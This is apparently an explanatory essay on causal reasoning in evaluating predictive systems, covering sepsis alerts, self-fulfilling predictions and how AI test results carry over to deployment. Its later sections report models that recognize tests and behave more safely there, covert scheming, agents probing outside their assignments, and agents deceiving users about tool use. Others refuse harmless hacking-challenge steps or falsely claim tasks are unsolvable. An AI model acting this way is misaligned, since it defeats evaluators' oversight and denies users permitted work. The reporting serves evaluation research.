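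One of the model's weaknesses was its use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who have ordered antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so even an accurate alert at that point may not be useful. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when evaluators used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis.

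Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, range across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

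The second version is clearly better, and its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians had acted on a suspicion of sepsis. But at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. A hospital can use the study to choose between the versions, but not to estimate how many lives either one saves, because the study measured accuracy rather than benefit.

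The other alert is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers developed at Johns Hopkins. In its best-known study, published in 2022, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they presented, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7% in relative terms, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

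Nobody assigned staff in this study to respond quickly or slowly, although the commentary calls it a trial that showed reduced mortality. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that slow responses may have come from small or overwhelmed teams, whose patients might have done worse with or without the alert. Unusual symptoms could also confound the comparison, because doctors may take longer to confirm sepsis in patients who have them and find it harder to treat.

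The two mortality figures imply rates of about 14.3% after a prompt confirmation and 17.6% otherwise. Suppose prompt confirmation has no effect, and mortality is 13% on calm wards and 20% on overwhelmed ones. If overwhelmed wards account for a fifth of the prompt confirmations and two-thirds of the other cases, mortality would be 14.4% and 17.7%, close to the observed rates. Confounding would have to be this strong, even after the adjustments, to explain the whole difference. That is possible but a lot to assume, so the study is still some evidence that prompt responses help.

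A hospital deciding whether to buy TREWS also needs to know the effect of installing it, which this comparison can't estimate because all the patients had the alert. Even a perfect adjustment would give only the effect of confirming the alert promptly. Without TREWS, doctors might have recognized some of these cases just as early.

The study is more informative about whether staff pay attention to alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, 73% of them within three hours. The commentary reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023. The hospitals and measures differ, but a gap this wide could easily affect outcomes more than a modest difference in AUC.

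Randomized studies of other sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that an alert in a Thai hospital raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Faster antibiotics could plausibly reduce deaths, but faster treatment doesn't by itself show that fewer patients died. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* includes one randomized study that found lower mortality and another that found no material effect on its sepsis outcomes. In a third evaluation, which wasn't randomized, mortality seemed to fall after hospitals deployed a model, but once researchers added a control group, the estimate was imprecise and consistent with no effect.

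### Predictions that come true because people act on them

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a hospital can reach the wrong conclusion about whether a model is harmful if it judges this by whether the model's predictions stay accurate after deployment.

In one example, a medical center gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only patients with a good chance of surviving another six months, and it builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, but their tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the center stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

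Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumors and 100 have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for patients with fast-growing tumors and makes no difference for the others. The model gives patients with slow-growing tumors the better score.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors with slow-growing tumors | Survivors with fast-growing tumors | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
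| Everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Only fast-growing | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| No one | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

The center first treats everyone, and a model trained on its records predicts 70% survival for slow-growing tumors and 50% for fast-growing ones. The center then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. Twenty more patients die within six months. The AUC still rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients with poor predictions now do even worse, so an engineer who monitors only the AUC would report an improvement.

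The engineer might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that works. If a center that treated no one starts treating the patients with fast-growing tumors, it saves 20 lives, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A successful dropout warning would have the same problem, because every high-risk student whom a counselor helps to graduate counts as a prediction error.

van Amsterdam and colleagues show that in a simple setting, a change in AUC does reveal whether deployment helped. There must be two kinds of patients in stable proportions, an old policy of treating everyone or no one, and a new policy that treats only one kind. The analyst also has to know which old policy applied and whether the model directs treatment to patients with good or bad predictions. Real hospitals rarely fit this description. The researchers recommend a cluster-randomized trial, in which some caregivers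 get access to the model at random and others don't.

The researchers also studied calibration, which measures whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. In the harmful case above, the model still predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumors when only 30% of those patients survive, so a calibration check would reveal a change. They proved that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if it changes no treatment, or changes treatment only where doing so does not affect the outcome.

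They go too far in concluding that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. If the center switches from treating everyone to treating only fast-growing tumors, survival and calibration stay the same, and 100 patients avoid the side effects of a treatment that wasn't helping them. The model is then useful in the same way as the rain forecast in the umbrella example.

A milder form of the problem could have affected the test of Epic's second version. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if, among other signs, clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to do both could therefore help make its own prediction correct. Only the second version triggered alerts during the study, so this would favor it. But the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites, which suggests any such effect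 was small.

### Deployment as a policy intervention

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should treat deploying a predictive system as a policy intervention. The working paper, whose more than 30 authors include Perdomo, concerns systems that help institutions make decisions about people.

The argument starts with the people who decide whether to act on a prediction. In one pilot study, researchers randomly gave caseworkers access to a tool that recommended programs for job seekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so better recommendations would have made little difference. By contrast, a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University found that an advising program guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial tested advice and data together, so it doesn't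 show how much the predictions contributed, but a university that wants to adopt the whole program doesn't need to separate their effects.

Institutions also tend to introduce predictive systems alongside other reforms. When New Jersey almost eliminated cash bail in 2017, it also required judges to consider an algorithm's estimate of each defendant's risk. Comparing jail populations before and after that year would mix the effects of the two changes.

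Liu and colleagues also want evaluators to ask what the institution would do without the system. They adopt the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for the usual alternative, such as a judge's own discretion or a list of priority groups for housing. A model that is far from perfect may still improve on such a list. But even an accurate model may not add enough to justify the cost of building and maintaining it. Wisconsin's school-based list is a cheap alternative of this kind, and hiring more counselors would be another.

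This account of what a buyer needs to know is convincing, but a trial isn't the only way to find it out. Liu and colleagues also propose observational methods for evaluation. Accuracy is still useful for ruling systems out. A hospital can reject an alert that misses two-thirds of cases and is usually wrong when it fires, without running a trial to measure its effect on deaths.

### One trial for several versions

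A practical objection to the interventionist view is that developers update models faster than anyone can run trials. The four health systems that tested Epic's second version had each tuned it to their own patients, so a trial across all four would have tested four slightly different models. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) proposes a way to reuse data from one randomized trial to judge later versions.

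If a new model would give a patient the same output as a model in the trial, the outcomes of similar patients in the trial show what to expect. But there are two complications. Clinicians may respond differently to the same alert if they trust the new model more or less, and the new model may alert for patients who never received an alert in the trial. Chen and Oberst handle these complications with four assumptions:

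1. A model affects patients only through its output and its overall performance, which a single number can summarize.
2. For a given output, better overall performance never makes a patient's outcome worse.
3. When a model gives a neutral output, such as no alert, patients do as well as they would without any model.
4. Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

Suppose a trial compares no alerts with a model that alerts when a patient's risk score exceeds 50. In the group with the model, patients have these survival rates:

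| Risk score | Share of patients | Output in the trial | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50 | 30% | Alert | 80% |
| 40 to 50 | 10% | No alert | 95% |
| Below 40 | 60% | No alert | 99% |

Overall survival is 92.9%. The developer wants to lower the threshold to 40, and the new version has the same overall performance. The trial gives the expected outcomes for everyone except the middle group, who never received alerts. Under the four assumptions alone, their survival could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so overall survival could be between 83.4% and 93.4%.

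The lower end is unrealistic because it assumes that an alert would kill everyone in the middle group. Chen and Oberst acknowledge that their bounds are pessimistic and suggest that an analyst might sometimes assume alerts do no harm, which narrows the range to between 92.9% and 93.4%. If the developer raised the threshold to 60 instead, there would be no such gap, because the trial already shows how patients with scores from 50 to 60 do without an alert.

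The second and third assumptions are partly testable if the trial includes at least two models. When both models alert for the same patients, those patients shouldn't do worse under the better-performing model. When neither model alerts, patients should do equally well under both. A clear difference would refute the assumption, although finding none doesn't prove it. The third assumption is worth testing because clinicians who trust an accurate model may assume a patient is safe when it doesn't alert. Chen and Oberst recommend trials of several models at once, both to allow these tests and to cover more possible updates.

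They also simulated a case in which the most accurate update doesn't lead to the best survival. One new model has an accuracy of 62.5% and another 47.5%, but survival is about 48% with the first and 71% with the second. Many of the first model's alerts are for obvious cases that clinicians are already watching, while the second model's alerts are for patients who gain much more from attention. The lower bound on survival with the second model is about 70%, well above the 57% survival with the best model in the trial. A hospital in this position could justify updating to the second model without a new trial.

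The method still needs a randomized trial, and the trial's patients and clinical practice must resemble those at the time of the update. It also suits alerts better than chatbots. An alert is either on or off, so two versions of an alert system often agree. An update to a language model can change the wording of nearly every answer, so an analyst would have to group answers into broader categories, such as "recommends antibiotics", and assume that the wording within each category doesn't matter. If that assumption is doubtful, the developer needs new evidence from users, which it could collect during a staged release.

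## When does it matter why a model passed or failed a test?

A developer who uses a test result to justify deployment relies on an assumption about what caused the result, but rarely states it. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with fraud. It may have learned to refuse fraud requests in general. It may also be reacting to blunt wording that real criminals avoid, to requests that were in its training data, or to signs that someone is testing it. The score is the same in each case, but only the first explanation is a good reason to expect the model to refuse real criminals.

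A test result can be expected to carry over to deployment only if whatever produced it is also present there. A developer who can't explain the 95 refusals can claim only that the model refuses requests like these under test conditions. If the refusals continue after the developer rewords the requests and removes the signs of a test, the developer has grounds to claim that the model responds to the purpose of a request. That claim covers far more of what real users will ask.

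### How much can test recognition distort a result?

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test *evaluation awareness*. Let r be the share of cases that a model takes for tests, m₁ its rate of misbehavior in those cases, and m₀ its rate in all others. If recognition is the only relevant difference between the test and deployment, then

deployment rate − test rate = (r_test − r_deployment) × (m₀ − m₁).

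Suppose a model classifies 99% of test cases and 5% of real conversations as tests. It misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 10% of the others. Its misbehavior rate is then about 1.1% in the test and about 9.6% in deployment. The test would be accurate if the model behaved the same whether or not it classified a case as a test, even if it recognized every test case. The test would also be accurate if the model classified real conversations as tests just as often as it does test cases.

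Models can often recognize tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave transcripts of work by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, the copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" revealed many of the tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that 12 models could all tell tests from real use, with an AUC above 0.75. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, mention an accidental clue in a safety test called AgentHarm, whose error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark".

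These figures measure how well a model can spot a test when asked, but it may not notice one while it is working. Evaluators therefore also look for statements such as "this appears to be a test" in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Williams and colleagues found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's runs on alignment tests (tests of whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend), compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

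Such counts miss cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites an example from the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the report that Anthropic published with the model. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 detected 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the rate at which the model mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only these unprompted mentions would suggest that recognition had become rarer.

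How often an evaluator detects evaluation awareness also depends on whether they can read the model's full reasoning or only a summary. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of evaluation awareness in 5.1% of the full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries.

Researchers have tried to get around this by reading a model's internal activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with probes, which are simple classifiers that take these activations as input. The probes distinguished test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the correlation between a probe's score and what the model wrote about being tested stayed below 0.19.

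Donnelly and colleagues made this easier to study by training a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that a prompt was a test, without discussing tests in its reasoning. They tried ten probes and two other kinds of method for reading activations, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. The model printed the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in a safety test called HarmBench. Telling the model in its instructions that the interaction was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. Models may recognize some safety tests much less often than exams. However, the original model had mentioned being tested in about 14% of HarmBench cases, so the trained model probably recognizes some tests without printing the sign.

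### What happens when researchers change the belief?

The other factor, m₀ − m₁, is a causal effect and is much harder to measure. Several studies have found that models behave more safely when their reasoning mentions a test. That correlation could arise even if believing it was a test had no effect on behavior. For example, a crude request for bomb instructions both looks like a test and is easy to refuse.

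A model's belief that it is being tested also comes in different forms. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from "the user is testing my boundaries". Across the conditions tested, the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it gave the first interpretation. An average over both kinds of belief could hide two large and opposite effects.

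Researchers can test whether a model's belief that it is being evaluated affects its behavior by changing that belief and measuring the behavior again. The simplest way is to tell the model that it is being evaluated. *HarvestBench* (2026) describes a game that measures whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. When told that the game was an evaluation, Anthropic's Sonnet model killed 10% of the animals instead of 19%, while the smaller Haiku model showed no statistically significant change. When also told that the treatment of animals counted toward the score, both models killed fewer than 1%.

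The drop from 19% to 10% is good evidence of an effect for Sonnet. It may understate the effect, because many models already described the game as a simulation without being told. The drop below 1% is harder to interpret, because an agent that loses points for killing animals has a reason to spare them whether or not it thinks the game is a test. Still, the contrast suggests that recognizing a test matters less when the model can't tell what the test is measuring.

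A second approach is to edit the model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, did this with OpenAI in a September 2025 study of training models not to "scheme", or secretly pursue goals that their developers or users don't share. According to Donnelly and colleagues, inserting or deleting reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite a 2026 study that used the same technique on open models and found little or no effect on the models' answers.

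Both results can be right, since the studies covered different models and different behavior. A small effect from editing also doesn't show that recognition is harmless, because after the sentence "this is a test" is deleted, the model may still recognize the test from the clues that led it to write that sentence.

The third approach, changing the internal activity, avoids that problem but creates another. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons (individual units in the network) whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. They then held these neurons at their average level for ordinary sentences. Before the intervention, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark.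 Holding 5,000 neurons at that average level reduced the share to at most 1.4%. Holding enough of these neurons at that level also made the open model QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests.

Feng and colleagues found another explanation for much of the drop, so it doesn't prove that QwQ-32B refuses because it thinks someone is testing it. They first looked only at questions on which the model didn't mention a test with or without the intervention. On these questions, holding 30,000 neurons in place still reduced refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced them to 54.5%. When they repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal, about half of the lost refusals came back. Comparing these runs gave the following breakdown.

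| How the intervention reduced refusals | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|
| The reasoning no longer mentioned a test | 4% to 10% |
| The neurons stopped promoting refusal directly | 48% to 57% |
| Unspoken recognition became weaker, or something else changed inside the model | 39% to 47% |

The intervention therefore partly switched off refusal itself. A developer who used it to estimate how QwQ-32B behaves when it doesn't suspect a test would overestimate how dangerous the model is, because about half of the drop is unrelated to recognition. The last row doesn't separate unspoken recognition from other internal changes, so recognition could account for anywhere from almost none to about half of the drop. These shares also come from a single model.

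The interventions show that a model's belief that it is being tested can change its behavior, but the effect varies so much between models that a developer can't rely on an estimate from another developer's model. Measuring the effect directly gets harder as models recognize tests more often. If a model recognizes 99% of test cases as tests, an evaluator with 1,000 cases has only about ten from which to estimate m₀, and usually doesn't know which ten they are. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested. This was reasonable, because more runs of the same tests would have added little information about m₀.

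### Why did it fail?

Failures can be as misleading as passes. Dubois and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested a model on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the transcripts, they found the agent had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they used a language model to classify whole transcripts. While checking its labels, they found that some models had abandoned a challenge and claimed it was unsolvable or that the test software was broken.

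The implications of a low score depend on its cause. If the agent lacked the skill, an attacker with the same model will probably fail too. If it refused, an attacker who can get around the refusals may succeed. If a tool was missing, the score mainly measures the test setup. A failed search for a dangerous ability sets only a lower bound on it, but transcripts that show why the agent failed also show whether the true level is likely to be much higher.

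### Do patterns across models reveal causes?

Researchers can also look for causes by comparing many models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research finding that evaluation awareness rises steadily with model size across several families of open models. It also gives a rival explanation, that a model may only seem to recognize tests because its training data contained the test questions. This could produce the same pattern if larger models remember more of their training data.

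A model's size, training data and release date tend to change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability, so a better score didn't necessarily mean progress on safety. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats the problem as confounding. It discusses the finding that newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but developers have also increasingly fitted their training data to the kinds of tasks in benchmarks.

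Suppose every model released after a certain date has both a new architecture and benchmark-like training data, and every older model has neither. No statistical adjustment can then separate the effects of the two, because no model has one without the other. König and colleagues describe a study that addressed this problem by giving all the models extra training on material relevant to the test before comparing them. They point out that this changes the question from what the original training achieved to how well each model adapts to the task.

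Outsiders also see only the models that companies chose to release. If a company releases only models that are very capable, very safe, or both, those models can appear to show a trade-off between capability and safety, just as the shortlisted products did for accuracy and security.

Whether the cause matters depends on the decision. A government institute that wants to know which of next year's models will need harder-to-recognize tests can predict this from model size for as long as larger models recognize tests more often. A developer who hopes to reduce recognition by training a smaller model is assuming that size causes recognition. If larger models recognize more tests because the questions are familiar, the developer would do better to remove those questions from the training data.

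### Cheaper substitutes for the ideal experiment

The ideal experiment would be to train the same model twice with only one choice changed. This costs too much for the largest models, so researchers use substitutes. König and colleagues assess these substitutes for internal and external validity. They add *statistical validity*, which depends on whether there are enough data for a reliable estimate, and *construct validity*, which depends on whether the researchers changed and measured what their question is about.

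| Design | What researchers do | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy model | Run the experiment on a much smaller model | External validity: the effect may differ at full size |
| Proxy treatment or outcome | Use a cheaper version of the training change or of the measurement | Construct validity: the result may answer a different question |
| Observational study | Compare existing models that differ in their training | Internal validity: confounding |
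| Single-run study | Compare parts of one training run, such as documents included and left out | Internal validity: training on one part affects the others |

Small models can be very good proxies for large ones. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But such predictions often fail when the training data or other settings change, and an ability that appears only in large models can't be studied in small ones. Only experiments at a larger scale can show whether a given prediction holds.

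Privacy research shows how a proxy treatment can mislead developers. To estimate how much private text a model might reveal, researchers often take a finished model and train it on the same documents several times. But in the main phase of training, a model typically sees each document once and largely forgets the ones it saw early. The proxy therefore tends to overestimate how much the model would reveal, and a developer who relies on it might sacrifice too much performance to protect privacy.

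Observational studies avoid both problems because they use real models at full size. But they are subject to confounding, and their samples are small because few large models are fully documented. Pooling several model families gives more data, but the same training choice can have different effects in different families, so the average effect may not apply to the model a developer is building.

Single-run studies can have large samples even though they use only one model. One used the same design as the Wisconsin dropout study. A language model stores frequent pieces of words as single units, and the frequency cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, so researchers compared pieces just above and just below it. Other researchers randomly choose which artificial records to add to the training data, which removes confounding. The remaining problem is interference, because every record changes the same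 model and so may change how the model responds to other records.

König and colleagues don't estimate how often these threats lead to wrong conclusions, so their framework is more useful as a checklist than as a reason to dismiss any one design. The framework matters most when a developer claims that a training method made a model safe. If the evidence comes from a small model, the cause is well established for that model but only assumed for the large one. The developer can test the finished large model before release, but then has to ask again why the model passed.

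### Following AI agents like patients

*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) uses a cohort study, a method from public health, to look for the causes of misbehavior. In a cohort study, researchers follow a group of people, record habits such as smoking as they arise, and compare what happens to those with and without the habit. Jiang and Colditz did the same with 200 AI agents built on nine models. Each agent worked through the same 18 tasks in a simulated workplace.

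One study examined whether "curiosity" is associated with "probing" in AI agents. It counted an agent as curious if the agent opened a file in its task folder that it had been told the task didn't need. It counted an agent as probing if the agent went outside its assignment, for example by searching the system or trying something that the software blocked. Curiosity occurred in 834 of the 3,600 tasks (23%) and probing in 641 (18%). After adjustment for the model, the task and how far the agent had got, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high if the agent had already been curious during the task (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55).

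Jiang and Colditz estimate that, if the association is causal, eliminating curiosity could prevent 25% of probing (interval 5% to 38%). They suggest limiting which files an agent can open. But suppose some agents get stuck and look for help, first inside the folder and then outside it. Being stuck would then cause both behaviors, and locking the folder might only send the agents outside sooner.

The agents' behavior over time doesn't show whether curiosity causes probing. Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the later twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. By a rough calculation, that fall would reduce probing by only two or three percentage points even if curiosity caused a quarter of all probing, and a change that small is within the uncertainty of the measured trend.

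A second study followed 106 agents through 20 data analysis tasks each, and 30% of the 2,120 answers were wrong or missing. Agents that had checked their data more often on earlier tasks did better on the next one. Each standard deviation of extra checking was associated with 18% lower odds of a wrong or missing answer (interval 2% to 33%). If checking caused this difference, having every agent check as often as the top quarter did would prevent about 7% of these errors, though the interval runs from 0% to 14%.

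Jiang and Colditz defend observation on the grounds that an agent told to be curious demonstrates obedience, not curiosity. That is a fair objection to assigning curiosity, but researchers could still test the remedy of locking files that agents don't need. Making people smoke for an experiment would be unethical, but researchers could easily lock these files for a random half of 200 agents and count how often each half probes. Until someone does this, the association between opening unneeded files and probing is better suited to prediction. A company could monitor an agent more closely once it opens a file it doesn't need, which would be useful even if curiosity doesn't cause probing.

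### When the cause can stay unknown

Suppose a company draws 200 jobs at random from its own backlog and gives them to a coding agent, with the tools and instructions it would have in deployment. The agent fails 120 of them. It may lack the skill, refuse harmless requests or misread the company's file formats. The company can reject this version of the agent without finding out which, because whatever caused the failures will also affect its work on the rest of the backlog. Similarly, a security firm that wants an assistant for tasks like those in Cybench shouldn't buy one that refuses to do them, even if it has the skill. The cause matters if the firm wants to fix the problem, or if the vendor claims that an update has fixed it.

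Williams and colleagues apply the same idea to forecasting misbehavior. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count several kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model used. Because the prompts are real, they contain few cues that the model is being tested. On all three measures, signs of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the level in real use.

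The researchers checked their forecasts against what happened after three releases of GPT-5 models. When the frequency of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the cases where they could compare it with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time. A developer can use such a forecast without knowing why a model misbehaves.

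The forecasts still had serious errors. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate on average than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. So the forecasters needed a causal explanation of their own errors, though not of the model's behavior.

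Simulated deployment is also poorly suited to finding rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. New tools may also allow failures that no earlier conversation would trigger. Evaluators have to construct extreme situations to look for such failures, and a model that behaves well in them may do so because it recognized the test.

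## How strong must evidence be before someone acts on it?

Tests and simulations can miss rare failures, so a developer has to decide whether to release a system without being able to rule out harm. The chance of harm that should stop a release depends on how the damage from releasing an unsafe system compares with the damage from holding back a safe one.

### The threshold for holding a system back

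Let p be the probability that a system is harmful. Holding back a harmless system wastes its benefits, a loss of L_hold. Releasing a harmful system causes a loss of L_miss. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L_hold if the developer holds the system back and p × L_miss if the developer releases it. Holding back is the better choice when

p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_hold,

which rearranges to

p > L_hold / (L_hold + L_miss).

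The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability at which the better action changes. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary restriction, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

Suppose 2% of systems of a certain type are harmful. Evaluators see a warning sign in one system, such as an agent opening files it doesn't need, that appears in 40% of harmful systems and 10% of harmless ones. The sign is four times as common among harmful systems, so its likelihood ratio is 4. It raises the odds of harm from 2:98 to 8:98, a probability of about 7.5%, so the developer should hold the system back.

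As in the cohort study of AI agents, opening unneeded files can be a useful warning even if it doesn't cause the harm.

But the developer can't say that the system is harmful, because 92.5% of systems with this sign are harmless. Holding it back is a *precautionary decision*, a restriction someone adopts because they haven't ruled out harm, without finding that harm would occur. Starting from a 2% chance of harm, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 is enough to justify holding the system back, but the developer would need about 930 to be 95% sure that it is harmful.

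The developer can decide without knowing exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the probability of a problem is 7.5%, holding back is right whenever a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Two executives who put the ratio at 15 and 50 would both hold back, even though they disagree about the stakes.

The likelihood ratio depends on how the evaluators found the sign. Suppose they checked ten independent signs, each as informative as the first, and reported only that at least one appeared. That would happen with 99% of harmful systems and 65% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 1.5 and the probability of harm about 3%, which is too low to justify holding the system back.

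L_miss also depends on a causal claim, because it should include only the harm that holding the system back would prevent. If half the harm would happen anyway because people would use a rival's model, a miss is 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 19. The threshold rises to 9.5%, and the warning sign no longer justifies the restriction. As with the umbrella, a forecast is enough to justify acting only if the developer already has reason to think the action works.

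### The cost of false alarms

Of 10,000 systems like the one in the example, 1,060 would show the warning sign. Holding them all back would stop 80 harmful systems and 980 harmless ones. If holding back a harmless system causes a loss of one unit and deploying a harmful one causes a loss of 19, the policy causes losses of 980 units and prevents losses of 1,520. If deploying a harmful system caused a loss of only ten units, the policy would prevent losses of 800 and do more harm than good.

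A false alarm that keeps a safe system out of use can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Waymo's comparison with human drivers implies that its cars avoided about 840 injury crashes. If that estimate is roughly right, a regulator who kept the cars off the road until someone ran a randomized trial would have allowed most of those crashes to happen.

Decision-makers may also misjudge the two losses. A regulator can easily underestimate L_hold because nobody can identify the people a delayed product would have helped. A developer can underestimate L_miss because much of the harm falls on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

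A milder restriction has a lower threshold. Suppose limiting a system to vetted customers prevents as much harm as withholding it but gives up a fifth as much value. The threshold is then about 1%, so the original 2% risk would justify the restriction even without the warning sign.

### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments because of this risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

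Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists could report the probability of a hypothesis and let someone else decide whether to accept it. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has already made a value judgment.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, nevertheless defended the division of labor. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, partly because the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes. An evaluator who reports a 7.5% probability of harm lets a hospital with a threshold of 5% reject the system and a game studio with a threshold of 20% use it. Reporting only "safe" or "unsafe" would have misled one of them.

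Jeffrey's advice is good for a finished result, but evaluators have to make judgments before they have any probability to report. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas opposes the idea that scientists should keep values out of assessing evidence. Her earlier article on inductive risk, from 2000, discussed pathologists who looked at the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Counting the doubtful slides as tumors makes a false alarm more likely but a miss less likely.

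The same problem arises in AI evaluations. Suppose a model clearly succeeds in 3 of 100 hacking attempts and partly succeeds in another 6. If a company requires extra safeguards at a success rate of 5%, the decision depends on how the evaluator counts the partial successes. The evaluator can report both 3% and 9%, which roughly follows Jeffrey's advice. But the evaluator can't do this for every small choice in an evaluation.

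In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics have found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Steele's case rests partly on the form in which scientists must report their results. For example, an adviser who must describe a 7.5% risk as "low", "medium" or "high" can't avoid influencing the decision.

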